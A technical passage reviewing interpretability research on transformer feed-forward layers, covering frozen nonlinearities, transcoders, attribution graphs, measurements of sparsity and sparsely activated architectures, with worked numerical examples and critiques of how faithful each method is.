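But 30% of 331 million is about 99 million weights, and the original model had 2.9 million parameters. The problem doesn't seem to be a poor choice of which weights to remove, since 47.6% of the weights in a random sample lowered the loss on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the weights, or 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 45 million. These estimates don't account for the effects of removing many weights together.

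Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of features would give a sparser description. For example, the model might process tokens partly according to their language or part of speech. The model had also seen only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling, so the share of interference weights could be different with more training.

### Freezing the nonlinear components

One way to recover a sum over paths is to freeze the nonlinear components, holding each at the value recorded on a particular input:

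| Operation | Ordinary formula | With the frozen value |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, before the learned scale | x_i / √(ε + mean of x²) | x_i / constant |
| SiLU | z · σ(z) | z · constant |
| Attention | Σ_j A_ij v_j | Σ_j constant_ij · v_j |

Arora and colleagues use these rules, where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The rules make each operation linear, so path expansion works through feed-forward layers too.

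For example, suppose a SiLU unit receives 3 from one feature and −1 from another. Its input is 2, which SiLU multiplies by σ(2) ≈ 0.88. If we hold that factor fixed, the features contribute about 2.64 and −0.88, which add up exactly to the unit's output, SiLU(2) ≈ 1.76.

These contributions don't predict the unit's output when one of the features is removed. Without the −1, the frozen formula gives 2.64, but the real unit would output SiLU(3) = 2.86. Without the 3, the formula gives −0.88, but the unit would output −0.27.

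The frozen factor also differs from the slope of the curve, which for SiLU is 1.09 at z = 2. The slope is better for predicting the effect of small changes, but multiplying it by the input gives 2.18 instead of the actual output, 1.76. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same contrast for whole models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. With the nonlinear terms held constant, the matrix of derivatives reproduced the model's output vector for a given input with an error of about one part in a million, but the ordinary matrix of derivatives didn't reproduce it. The small error is probably rounding, because the frozen map is exact by construction. A strongly nonlinear network with the same kinds of components would also pass this test, so the result isn't evidence that these models are close to linear.

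Gated layers need another rule because a SwiGLU unit, SiLU(u) · v, is still a product of u and v after σ(u) is frozen. With u = 2 and v = 3, the output is 5.28. The usual calculation multiplies each factor by its derivative, which would credit the full 5.28 to each factor, for a total of twice the output. Arora and colleagues halve the derivatives, so each factor gets 2.64 and the contributions add up to the output. The equal split is a convention, since setting either factor to zero would make the whole output zero.

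Freezing attention gives all the credit to the values and none to the queries and keys, which can hide how a head selects the tokens it attends to. In their two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If "D", "urs", "ley" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "D", the head attends to "urs". It can do this because a head in the first layer has already marked the position of "urs" with the token before it, "D". With the attention patterns frozen, the first-layer head gets no credit for this, even though the induction head depends on it.

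Differentiating through the attention pattern instead of freezing it doesn't reliably solve this problem. If the induction head already puts 99.9% of its attention on "urs", the derivative of that weight with respect to its score is about 0.001, so the token that made the match possible still gets almost no credit.

Freezing also fails to show why a unit is off. Suppose a ReLU receives 3 from a token that suggests computer code and −5 from a space. The output is 0, so the frozen factor is 0 and both contributions are 0. Yet without the space, the unit would output 3. Turner and colleagues found a similar transcoder feature. It is active on newlines in code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from responding to them. To measure such effects, they recalculate the feature's value without a given weight instead of freezing the feature's on/off state.

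A frozen account is therefore exact about how the recorded values produced one output, but it doesn't explain why those values arose.

### An argument for sparsity

If only a few units were responsible for each output, a person might be able to understand those units and check what switches them on. The argument that sparse nonlinear units make a transformer interpretable has four premises:

1. Between nonlinear units, contributions add up.
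2. On any one input, only a few units matter.
3. Each of those units has a meaning that a person can state.
4. The resulting account is true of the original model and holds on new inputs.

The contributions of separate units add exactly only while attention and normalization are held fixed. Even when they do, looking at them one at a time can be misleading. For the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the direct path in Turner and colleagues' model gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the feed-forward path to "ATION". The correct token, "E", wins because all three paths score it fairly highly, although none ranks it first.

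How many units matter depends on the behaviour and on how much error is acceptable. Arora and colleagues find that about 200 hidden units nearly account for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, but this is only a choice between two words. Many weak contributions can also outweigh a few strong ones. If ten units each add 1 to a logit and 2,000 others each add 0.01, the weak units contribute twice as much in total. If the weak contributions had random signs, they would mostly cancel. A list of active units also leaves out any that matter because they are off.

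The premise about meaning is, in my view of the evidence so far, the weakest for ordinary hidden units.

A unit that is active on only 1% of tokens may still respond to two unrelated features that each occur on 0.5%. The toy models suggest that rarity encourages this mixing. If each feature is active with probability p, sharing a dimension adds p²/3 to the loss and dropping a feature adds p/3, so the rarer the features, the smaller the loss from sharing relative to dropping. Researchers can train substitutes such as transcoders to get cleaner units, but Arora and colleagues note that these leave errors nobody can interpret and sometimes split one feature into several or let a specific feature absorb part of a general one.

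A simple account can also be wrong. A frozen model is exact on one input but may fail on the next, and an explanation of a substitute layer may not apply to the layer it imitates. Training a model with few connections doesn't guarantee a true account either. According to Turner and colleagues, Drori repeated an experiment of this kind and found that the resulting circuits were small and interpretable but could misrepresent what the model computed. Testing an account requires changing the units in the original model, on inputs that weren't used to build the account, and checking whether the outputs change as predicted.

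### Four kinds of sparse nonlinearity

"Sparse nonlinearity" can mean that few units are active, that few units are nonlinear, that units have few connections, or that few inputs need the nonlinearity. A network can have one of these properties without the others. In the two-ReLU solution to XOR, at most one unit is active at a time, but both units are nonlinear and connected to both inputs.

A single output is easier to explain when few units are active. But there are about 3.5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose ten active units out of 2,048, so an explanation of one token may involve none of the units that matter for the next.

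Using few nonlinear units, as Brenner and Koppe's recurrent networks do, limits the number of cases across all inputs. But all of these units could be active at once, and the linear part could still connect every unit to every other unit.

It is easier to work out what switches a unit on when it has few connections. If a unit takes input from only four others, and each of those is either off or on at a fixed value, a person can write out all 16 cases. There are also fewer weights to inspect, and so fewer through which interference could go unnoticed. But thousands of such units may be active on the same token.

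If few inputs need the nonlinearity, one linear map can describe a layer on most text, which frozen values can't do. That map may still be dense. In GPT-2 Small, it would have 768 inputs and 768 outputs, or 589,824 weights. It is also hard to tell which inputs the map describes accurately. Balogh's gates, which were meant to predict this for individual tokens, did only slightly better than chance.

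## Finding sparse nonlinear units in a trained model

When hidden units respond to unrelated features, researchers can train a substitute for the feed-forward layer with units that are easier to interpret. Recent work suggests that the model's own units are good enough for some purposes.

### Transcoders

Others had proposed transcoders, the wide, sparsely active imitations of a feed-forward layer, before Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, turned the idea into a method for tracing circuits. A transcoder has the form of an ordinary ReLU layer:

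z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the original layer, and each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's row of W_enc determines when it is active, and its column of W_dec is the vector it adds to the output. Training leaves the original model alone and minimizes

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term rewards accurate imitation and the second, called an L1 penalty, rewards sparsity. The penalty can make activations exactly zero. For one feature with a decoder column of length one, if a is the activation that would give the best imitation, minimizing (a − z)² + λz over z ≥ 0 gives z = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The penalty therefore removes weak features, but it also lowers the activations of strong ones below their ideal values. With λ = 0.2, an ideal activation of 0.08 becomes 0, and an ideal activation of 1 becomes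 0.9.

The older tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network of the same shape that learns to reproduce its input. It can find features before and after a feed-forward layer, but it doesn't describe how the layer computes the later ones from the earlier ones. For example, an experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames before the layer helps activate some feature after it. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this wouldn't show whether Polish surnames always have that effect, or whether English surnames would have it too.

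With transcoders in two layers, part of the answer is in the weights. If d_i is the decoder column of an earlier feature and e_j the encoder row of a later one, the earlier feature contributes

z_i(x) · (d_i · e_j)

to the later feature's input. The first factor depends on the text and the second is the same for every text. With d_i = (2, 1) and e_j = (1, −0.5), the fixed factor is 1.5, so the contribution is 3 where feature i has an activation of 2, and 0.6 where it has an activation of 0.4. This works because contributions add up between nonlinear units. (The formula leaves out normalization, which adds another factor that depends on the input. A path through an attention head also picks up the attention weight and the head's matrix W_O W_V.)

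The same split holds for the hidden units of an ordinary ungated layer, with columns of W₂ and rows of the later W₁ in place of d_i and e_j. Transcoder features are easier for people to interpret than these units, sometimes from the weights alone. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first layer, Dunefsky and colleagues compared the encoder row with every token's embedding. The best matches included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

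They also rated 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raters looked only at the texts that activated each feature most strongly, so they could have missed weaker responses to unrelated texts.

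### Replacing every feed-forward layer

Models often repeat a step over several layers, and with one transcoder per layer, this shows up as a long chain of nearly identical features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shorten the chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer but can add to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one:

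ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a_k

Here ŷ_ℓ is the imitation of layer ℓ's output and a_k holds the activations of the features at layer k. The activation function, JumpReLU, leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The sparsity penalty for each feature is proportional to

tanh(c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i)

where w_i is all of the feature's decoder columns joined into one vector. This penalty levels off for large activations, so it shrinks strong features less than an L1 penalty does. Including the length of w_i closes a loophole, because the transcoder could otherwise lower its penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder column.

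For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version merged into features at the first layer.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on a token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on a token, and an error of 21.7%.

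Replacing all the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model left its most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But two models can agree on the top token and still give very different probabilities to the rest.

To explain one output, they build a second version for that prompt alone. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, and they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, which preserves the original feed-forward outputs (Goodfire, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*). This version matches the original model exactly, whatever the quality of the features. Even a transcoder with no active features would match, because the error terms would then hold the entire output of every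 feed-forward layer.

An attribution graph is a diagram of this second version. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits, and each connection is an activation times a weight. The connections into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has one path each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for "Digital" lead to features that promote a D in the right place, and the other two paths do the same for A and G. All three paths then lead to a feature for "DAG". "National" hardly matters in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences the attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph.

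Error terms have no inputs, so a path traced backwards ends when it reaches one. In an example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began at errors. With per-layer transcoders, 37% traced back to the tokens. A more lenient score, the share of input to important nodes that comes from anything other than errors, was 80% and 78% respectively. These figures come from a single prompt and are calculated from the absolute values of connections, so they are shares of influence, not of correct predictions.

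Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so people see only a pruned graph. For another acronym, the score on the lenient measure fell from 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes to 0.70 for one with 55 and 0.58 for one with 27.

Researchers from five organizations have replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. It is expensive, though. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the number of parameters as

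e d² (L² + 3L) / 2

for a model with L layers and a residual stream of d dimensions, where the transcoder has e · d features per layer. With e = 32, a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B (L = 32 and d = 4,096) would need about 300 billion parameters, nearly forty times as many as the model itself.

### Mixtures of linear transforms

A transcoder feature can only add more or less of one fixed output. If a layer turned every country into its capital, a transcoder might need a separate feature for each country, whereas a single matrix might map all the country vectors to the right capitals. A preliminary update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, proposes to replace feed-forward layers with a sparse mixture of linear transforms:

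output ≈ Σ_k g_k(x) M_k x

Each M_k is a matrix, and only a few of the gates g_k are nonzero on any one token. When the gates are held fixed, the expression is linear in x.

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) takes a related approach with its "mixture of decoders", which splits a layer into many linear sublayers and uses only a few at a time. At the same level of sparsity, these imitate the original layer more accurately than transcoders do, including skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output. But ten active sublayers could be much harder to understand than ten active features, because a sublayer can be far larger. In GPT-2 Small, a full matrix as wide as the residual stream has about 384 times as many weights as a transcoder feature.

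### Circuits made of the model's own hidden units

Arora and colleagues question whether researchers need substitutes. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, using four sentence patterns. In the simplest, "The parents" takes "are" and "The parent" takes "is". In others, a second noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which takes "does".

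For each pattern, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank hidden units by their estimated effect on m, the difference between the logits of the correct and the incorrect verb. They then kept the top units, held all the others at their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. Their measure of success is

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_none is the difference with every unit held at its average. If the full model has a difference of 4, the circuit 3.7 and the fully averaged model 1, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, in which they averaged the circuit's units and kept the rest. If the circuit contains everything relevant, this should do as much damage as averaging all the units.

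Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders treated the entries of a feed-forward layer's output as its units. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the hidden units, before the second matrix (the down-projection), and found circuits about a hundred times smaller. This is probably because a single active hidden unit adds a vector with 4,096 entries to the output, so counting output entries can make one unit look like thousands.

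At first the circuits were somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder features. That gap closed when Arora and colleagues ranked the units using derivatives computed with nonlinear components of the model frozen. About 100 units were then enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. They ran the tests on the original model, so freezing can affect only which units they chose.

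Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 hidden units at every token position, so 200 is about 0.04% of them. But attention still ran as usual, and the averages could preserve anything the sentences had in common, such as a verb coming next.

The connections between units were less sparse. Starting from the top 1,000 units, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, an average of about 100 per unit, to reach a faithfulness of 80%. A circuit with few units can therefore still be very hard to follow.

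They also looked at 50 questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 hidden units, and they selected by hand 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Ameisen's team had found similar groups in a different model using a cross-layer transcoder.

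Multiplying a group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of the 50 questions, changing a single unit in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that a few units can have a large effect, but weaker evidence that each has a clear meaning. The explanation leaves out the other 234 units, and some of the chosen ones match their labels only loosely. According to the automatic descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" units responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" units to words ending in "un".

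Ameisen and colleagues had reported that transcoders beat hidden units by a wide margin, but in their comparison they set every hidden unit below some threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this doesn't apply the same tracing method to hidden units as to features. The two teams also used different models and measures, so the disagreement remains open.

### How many units matter

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the results on verbs. They treat a model as a graph in which each connection carries a vector into the residual stream. One kind of connection is what a single attention head brings from a single earlier token, and another is the output of an entire feed-forward layer. They keep only connections whose vectors exceed a threshold in size, set the rest to zero, and compare the next-token probabilities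 P with the original ones, Q:

error = ½ Σ |P(token) − Q(token)|

This measure is strict. If the original model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the reduced model gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the error is 0.3 even though the top token is the same.

The computation density is the area under the curve that plots this error against the share of connections kept. It is near 0 if a few connections are enough to reproduce the output, and 0.5 if the error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.

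Kervadec and colleagues measured 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia. The error fell roughly linearly, and the densities clustered around middle values. In OLMo 2 7B, keeping 30% of the connections preserved the most likely token but not the full set of probabilities. Density also varied between passages, and the same passages tended to produce dense computation in different models, with an average correlation of 0.48. Computation was denser for rare words than for common ones.

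Two choices probably make the models look denser than they are. Kervadec and colleagues rank connections by size, which is only a rough guide to importance, and they acknowledge that a better ranking could give lower densities. They also replace each removed contribution with zero instead of its average. If a thousand contributions each average 0.01 in the same direction, setting them to zero shifts the sum by 10, even if none of them carries information about the particular text.

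The estimate also gives almost no information about hidden units. In a model with 32 heads processing a 20-token text, a position has on average 336 attention connections per layer but only one feed-forward connection, which represents thousands of hidden units.

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, do study hidden units. They ask how many earlier hidden units and attention outputs determine whether a given unit is active. The input to a unit is a sum over these sources, so they score each source by how much its contribution varies across texts:

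(w · u)² · Var(c)

Here w is the unit's input weights, u is the vector that the source writes to the residual stream, and c is the source's activation after normalization. The method keeps the highest-scoring sources and holds the rest at their averages.

Knittel and Pfister tested the reduced input on pairs of tokens, one on which the unit was clearly active and one on which it wasn't. With only 5% of the sources, the reduced input ranked the two correctly more than 90% of the time in most layers of the GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B. They then cut the inputs of all hidden units in all layers at once. Perplexity barely changed at moderate levels of sparsity, whereas removing a random 25% of the inputs did noticeable damage.

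But a unit in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has more than 42,000 possible sources, so even 5% is over 2,100. Fewer matter on any one token, because most sources are inactive.

It is also unclear whether the sparsity persists in larger models. In the whole-model test, choosing sources separately for each unit stopped being much better than ordinary pruning at 5% to 10% in the two smaller GPT-2 models, at about 15% in the two larger ones, and at 15% to 25% in Qwen. Part of Qwen's higher figure may come from its gated layers, which need two accurate inputs for each unit.

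| Study | What the researchers removed | Replacement | What had to stay the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Hidden units | Average | The choice between two verb forms | About 200 units are enough |
| Knittel and Pfister | Inputs to each hidden unit | Average | Whether the unit is active | 5% to 10% of inputs are usually enough |
| Kervadec and colleagues | Attention from single tokens, whole feed-forward layers | Zero | All next-token probabilities | Error falls roughly in a straight line |

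These results are compatible because the studies removed different parts of the network and tried to preserve different aspects of its output. A few hundred units can determine the choice between two words even when the full set of probabilities depends on much more of the network. The premise that only a few units matter is therefore well supported for narrow choices, but not for everything a model computes on a given token. Repeating the density measurement on hidden units, replacing their activations with averages instead of zeros, would test the premise more directly.

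### Whether the explanation is true of the original model

A transcoder's errors are larger on some texts than on others. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal got their input. This is awkward for safety research, where unusual prompts often matter most.

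Features can also be at the wrong level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into several narrower features. Larger transcoders make smaller errors, but their features are narrower still and can be further from the concepts people care about. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for US cities might be inactive on New York and Los Angeles. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

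A transcoder with no errors and sensible features could still misrepresent how the model works. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that different algorithms can have the same effect; for example, there are many ways to sort a list.

The sparsity penalty can favour the wrong algorithm. Suppose a model maps Dallas to Texas in one layer and Texas to Austin in a later one. Per-layer transcoders need two active features to reproduce this. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single Dallas feature that writes "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" directly to the later layer's output. Both versions match the original outputs, but the cross-layer version has a lower penalty because it uses one feature. Replacing Texas with California in the residual stream would change the original model's output to "Sacramento", but the cross-layer version would still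 output "Austin".

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a toy model of Boolean functions, where the true circuit is known. It also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. The shorter paths that make cross-layer graphs easier to read may therefore sometimes be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues mention a possible case in the Copenhagen example, where the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other and the cross-layer graph doesn't.

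They checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. They also compared the effects of the same changes in the original model and in the version used to build the graph. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The sizes of the effects matched less well with larger transcoders, possibly because of the frozen normalization. The graphs therefore predict the effects of a change reasonably well over a few layers but poorly over many.

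Each graph also describes only one prompt. It can't show why attention went where it did. When Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer to a feature on the text after "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graph also leaves out features that matter because they are inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay off when a question is about a familiar person. Ameisen and colleagues had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin to find these features.

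The fixed weights between features apply to every prompt, so in principle they could give a more general account, but in practice interference makes most of them hard to understand. Ameisen and colleagues had more success with addition, where they could run Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and keep only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for numbers that end in 5. Even here, they mislabelled some features when they had only sample texts to judge from. They mistook one "6 + 9" feature for one that responds to any sum ending in 5, and noticed the mistake only because they could check every sum.

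## Training models to have sparse nonlinear units

A transcoder can misrepresent a model. Researchers can avoid this risk by training the model itself to have few active units or few nonzero connections, then directly examining the units that produce its output. But this constraint can make the model worse or increase the compute it needs, and it doesn't guarantee that people can interpret the units.

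### Hidden units that compete

An early attempt changed little more than the activation function. GELU(z) is close to z · σ(1.7z), where the sigmoid depends on one hidden unit alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over all the hidden units in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

SoLU makes the units compete. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU turns the first into (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature with its own unit passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four units loses three quarters of its length. Elhage and colleagues hoped this would push features to line up with single units.

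Models with softmax linear units (SoLU) performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss in performance was greater for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU removed this loss. At every size up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the model then performed like an ordinary one with 0.95 to 1.05 times as many parameters, and training was less than 1% slower.

To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at text on which a unit was strongly active, without knowing which model the unit came from. They had a minute or two to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of units passed in the standard models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference that could be chance with 60 units from each model. A 16-layer model with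 the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, so SoLU isn't responsible for the whole gain.

The LayerNorm that rescued performance also undid much of the competition. LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, so the denominator of the softmax cancels:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x ⊙ exp(x))

For example, SoLU shrinks (2, 2, 0, 0) to (0.88, 0.88, 0, 0), but LayerNorm then turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1), which has the same length as the vector that SoLU and LayerNorm produce from (4, 0, 0, 0). So a feature spread over several units can regain its magnitude when no single unit dominates.

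Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models used this loophole to keep features in superposition. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Far more of the unit's weak activations were on unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. He knew which examples were which, so this is only informal evidence. Still, the raters had judged units by their activations before the LayerNorm, while the rest of the model receives the activations after it.

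The researchers later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. A unit can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many things when weakly active, and training that rewards clean strong activations can increase this difference. SoLU therefore remains most useful as evidence for superposition, since performance fell when the models had less room for superposition and recovered when they regained it.

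### Linear units behind a sparse gate

SoLU makes most activations small, but not zero. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, uses exact zeros and drops the activation function altogether. The starting point is the mixture of experts, a layer made of several feed-forward networks in which a router picks a few for each token. Schug shrinks each expert to a single hidden unit and calls the result sgatlin, for sparsely gated linear neurons:

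output = Σ g_i (w_i · z) v_i, summed over the selected units

Each selected unit multiplies the layer's input z by the rank-one matrix g_i v_i w_iᵀ, where g_i is the unit's gate, w_i holds its input weights, and v_i is the vector it writes to the residual stream.

A layer has 16 parallel channels, and the gate selects the eight highest-scoring units in each, or 128 in total. In the version with 1.2 billion parameters, each channel has 5,776 units, which we can picture as a grid of 76 rows and 76 columns. The gate computes one score for each row and one for each column, and a unit's score is the sum of the two. The gate therefore needs only 152 row and column scores per channel to choose among all the units. For each token, about 0.14% of the layer's 92,416 units are active.

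Schug compared this layer with ordinary GELU and SwiGLU layers, a coarse mixture of 16 experts, and PEER, an earlier design with single-unit experts that do have an activation function. Schug trained several sizes of each kind of model at each of four compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations, and reports that replacing the feed-forward layers with sgatlin improved perplexity across the budgets.

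The comparison holds computation equal, but not memory. A GELU model with the same depth and width as the 1.2-billion-parameter one has about 20 million feed-forward weights, a sixtieth as many. Schug also notes that equal operation counts don't mean equal training times, because current hardware works best with dense matrices. The largest training runs used about 1/50,000 of the computation used to train GPT-3.

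The most surprising result comes from putting an activation function back, so that each unit computes φ(w_i · z) instead of w_i · z. These are the perplexities at the largest budget:

| Version of the layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear units | 18.19 |
| Linear units with PEER's router | 18.30 |
| With SiLU (Swish) | 20.64 |
| With GELU | 20.84 |
| With ReLU | 21.09 |

One possible explanation is that an activation function wastes selected units. A ReLU outputs zero when w_i · z is negative, whereas a linear unit can still add a negative multiple of v_i to the output. This hardly matters in a layer with thousands of active units, but here only 128 are available.

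### What the gate hides

With the gates fixed, the layer is a linear map of rank at most 128. But the gates change with every token, like the frozen factors in an ordinary feed-forward layer, so the linear map changes too.

The layer has a second nonlinearity besides the selection. Schug applies no softmax or other function to the scores, so each g_i is a linear function of z. A selected unit therefore contributes the product of two linear projections of the same input, like a hidden unit in a bilinear layer. Doubling z leaves the selection unchanged but quadruples the output. These products would make the layer nonlinear even if it always selected the same units, so the ablation does not isolate the effect of top-k selection, which Schug concludes is enough for nonlinear processing. Giving all selected units the same weight would separate the two effects, although the gate would then need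 a different training method.

So part of the difficulty has moved into the gate. A selected unit simply adds a multiple of one fixed vector, but it is harder to say why the layer selected it. Unlike a ReLU, which is on when its own input is positive, a unit in sgatlin is on when its score is among the eight highest of 5,776, so the same score can be enough on one token and too low on the next. All these scores also come from only 128 numbers computed from z, so superposition could easily return inside the gate.

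Schug studies interpretability in a smaller, four-layer model trained on TinyStories. He uses the list of gates to identify the linear map that the layer applied to a token, then searches other stories for tokens with similar lists. For "dog" in "big dog named Max", the ten closest matches included "cat", "bunny" and "kitten". For "Max", they were mostly other names. For "wore", they were unrelated words such as "of" and "could", and none was very close.

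These matches are weaker evidence than they look because the scores are linear in z, so tokens with similar inputs will tend to have similar gates. A search on the inputs themselves would be a useful control, since it might group the names and animals just as well.

Schug also tested whether the gates affect what the model recalls. In TinyStories, turtles are usually slow, so the model tends to continue "The turtle was" with "slow". Schug ran the model on such a prompt but took the gates from a prompt about a different noun, then measured how far the prediction moved towards that noun's adjective. A score of 0 means no movement, and 1 means the model behaved as it would on the other prompt. The effects were moderate. They were larger when Schug swapped the gates at the noun than at "was", and much larger when swapping them in all four layers than in any single layer.

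Only the gates came from the other prompt, so each w_i · z still depended on the original noun. We'd expect a moderate effect if the gates carry part of the fact and the units' inputs carry another part, though Schug suggests that some of the fact may also be in the embeddings.

### A language model with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, use a simpler design without a separate gate. They make the feed-forward layer much wider than usual, keep the ReLU, and set all but the K largest activations to zero:

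FFN(x) = W₂ TopK(ReLU(W₁x))

A unit's own activation now determines whether it is selected, so there is only one set of input weights to interpret, although the units still compete. However, the layer has to compute every activation before discarding most of them.

They trained 35 models on TinyStories, each with five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and varied the width and K. Most of their tests use a model with 8,192 hidden units per layer and K = 8, which leaves one unit in 1,024 active.

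To score a unit, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the texts that activated it most. It then used only that description to guess which of 20 new texts activated the unit. Half of them did, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages over 100 units were:

| Model | Hidden units per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
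| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse model scores 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss. The relative difference is larger when measured from the chance level of 0.5: the sparse model is 0.366 above chance, compared with 0.105 for the dense model. Most of the gain comes from activation sparsity rather than width, because a dense model of equal width scores only 0.667. However, the test favoured texts with strong activations, and results from SoLU suggest that weak ones can be less clean.

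Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of their models:

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of hidden units divided by 256. By this formula, going from 64 active units to eight raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. They take this as a sign that very sparse models needn't sacrifice performance. But 64 active units is already sparse. Matching the loss of the dense model took eight times as many units, which is a better guide to the price.

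They also looked for circuits behind single predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. When they set all but 11 hidden units to zero, the probability stayed at about 95% of its original value. When they switched off only those 11, it fell to a fifth of the original. The circuit includes units for the words "something" and "to", one for a character's hunger, and units in later layers that promote "eat".

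Over 16 prompts, the median circuit needed 12 units to keep 95% of the original probability, and for one prompt even 50 units were not enough. At most 40 units are active at each position, so a ten-token prompt can activate up to 400, and 12 is about 3% of that maximum. The circuits don't include the attention layers, which ran as usual.

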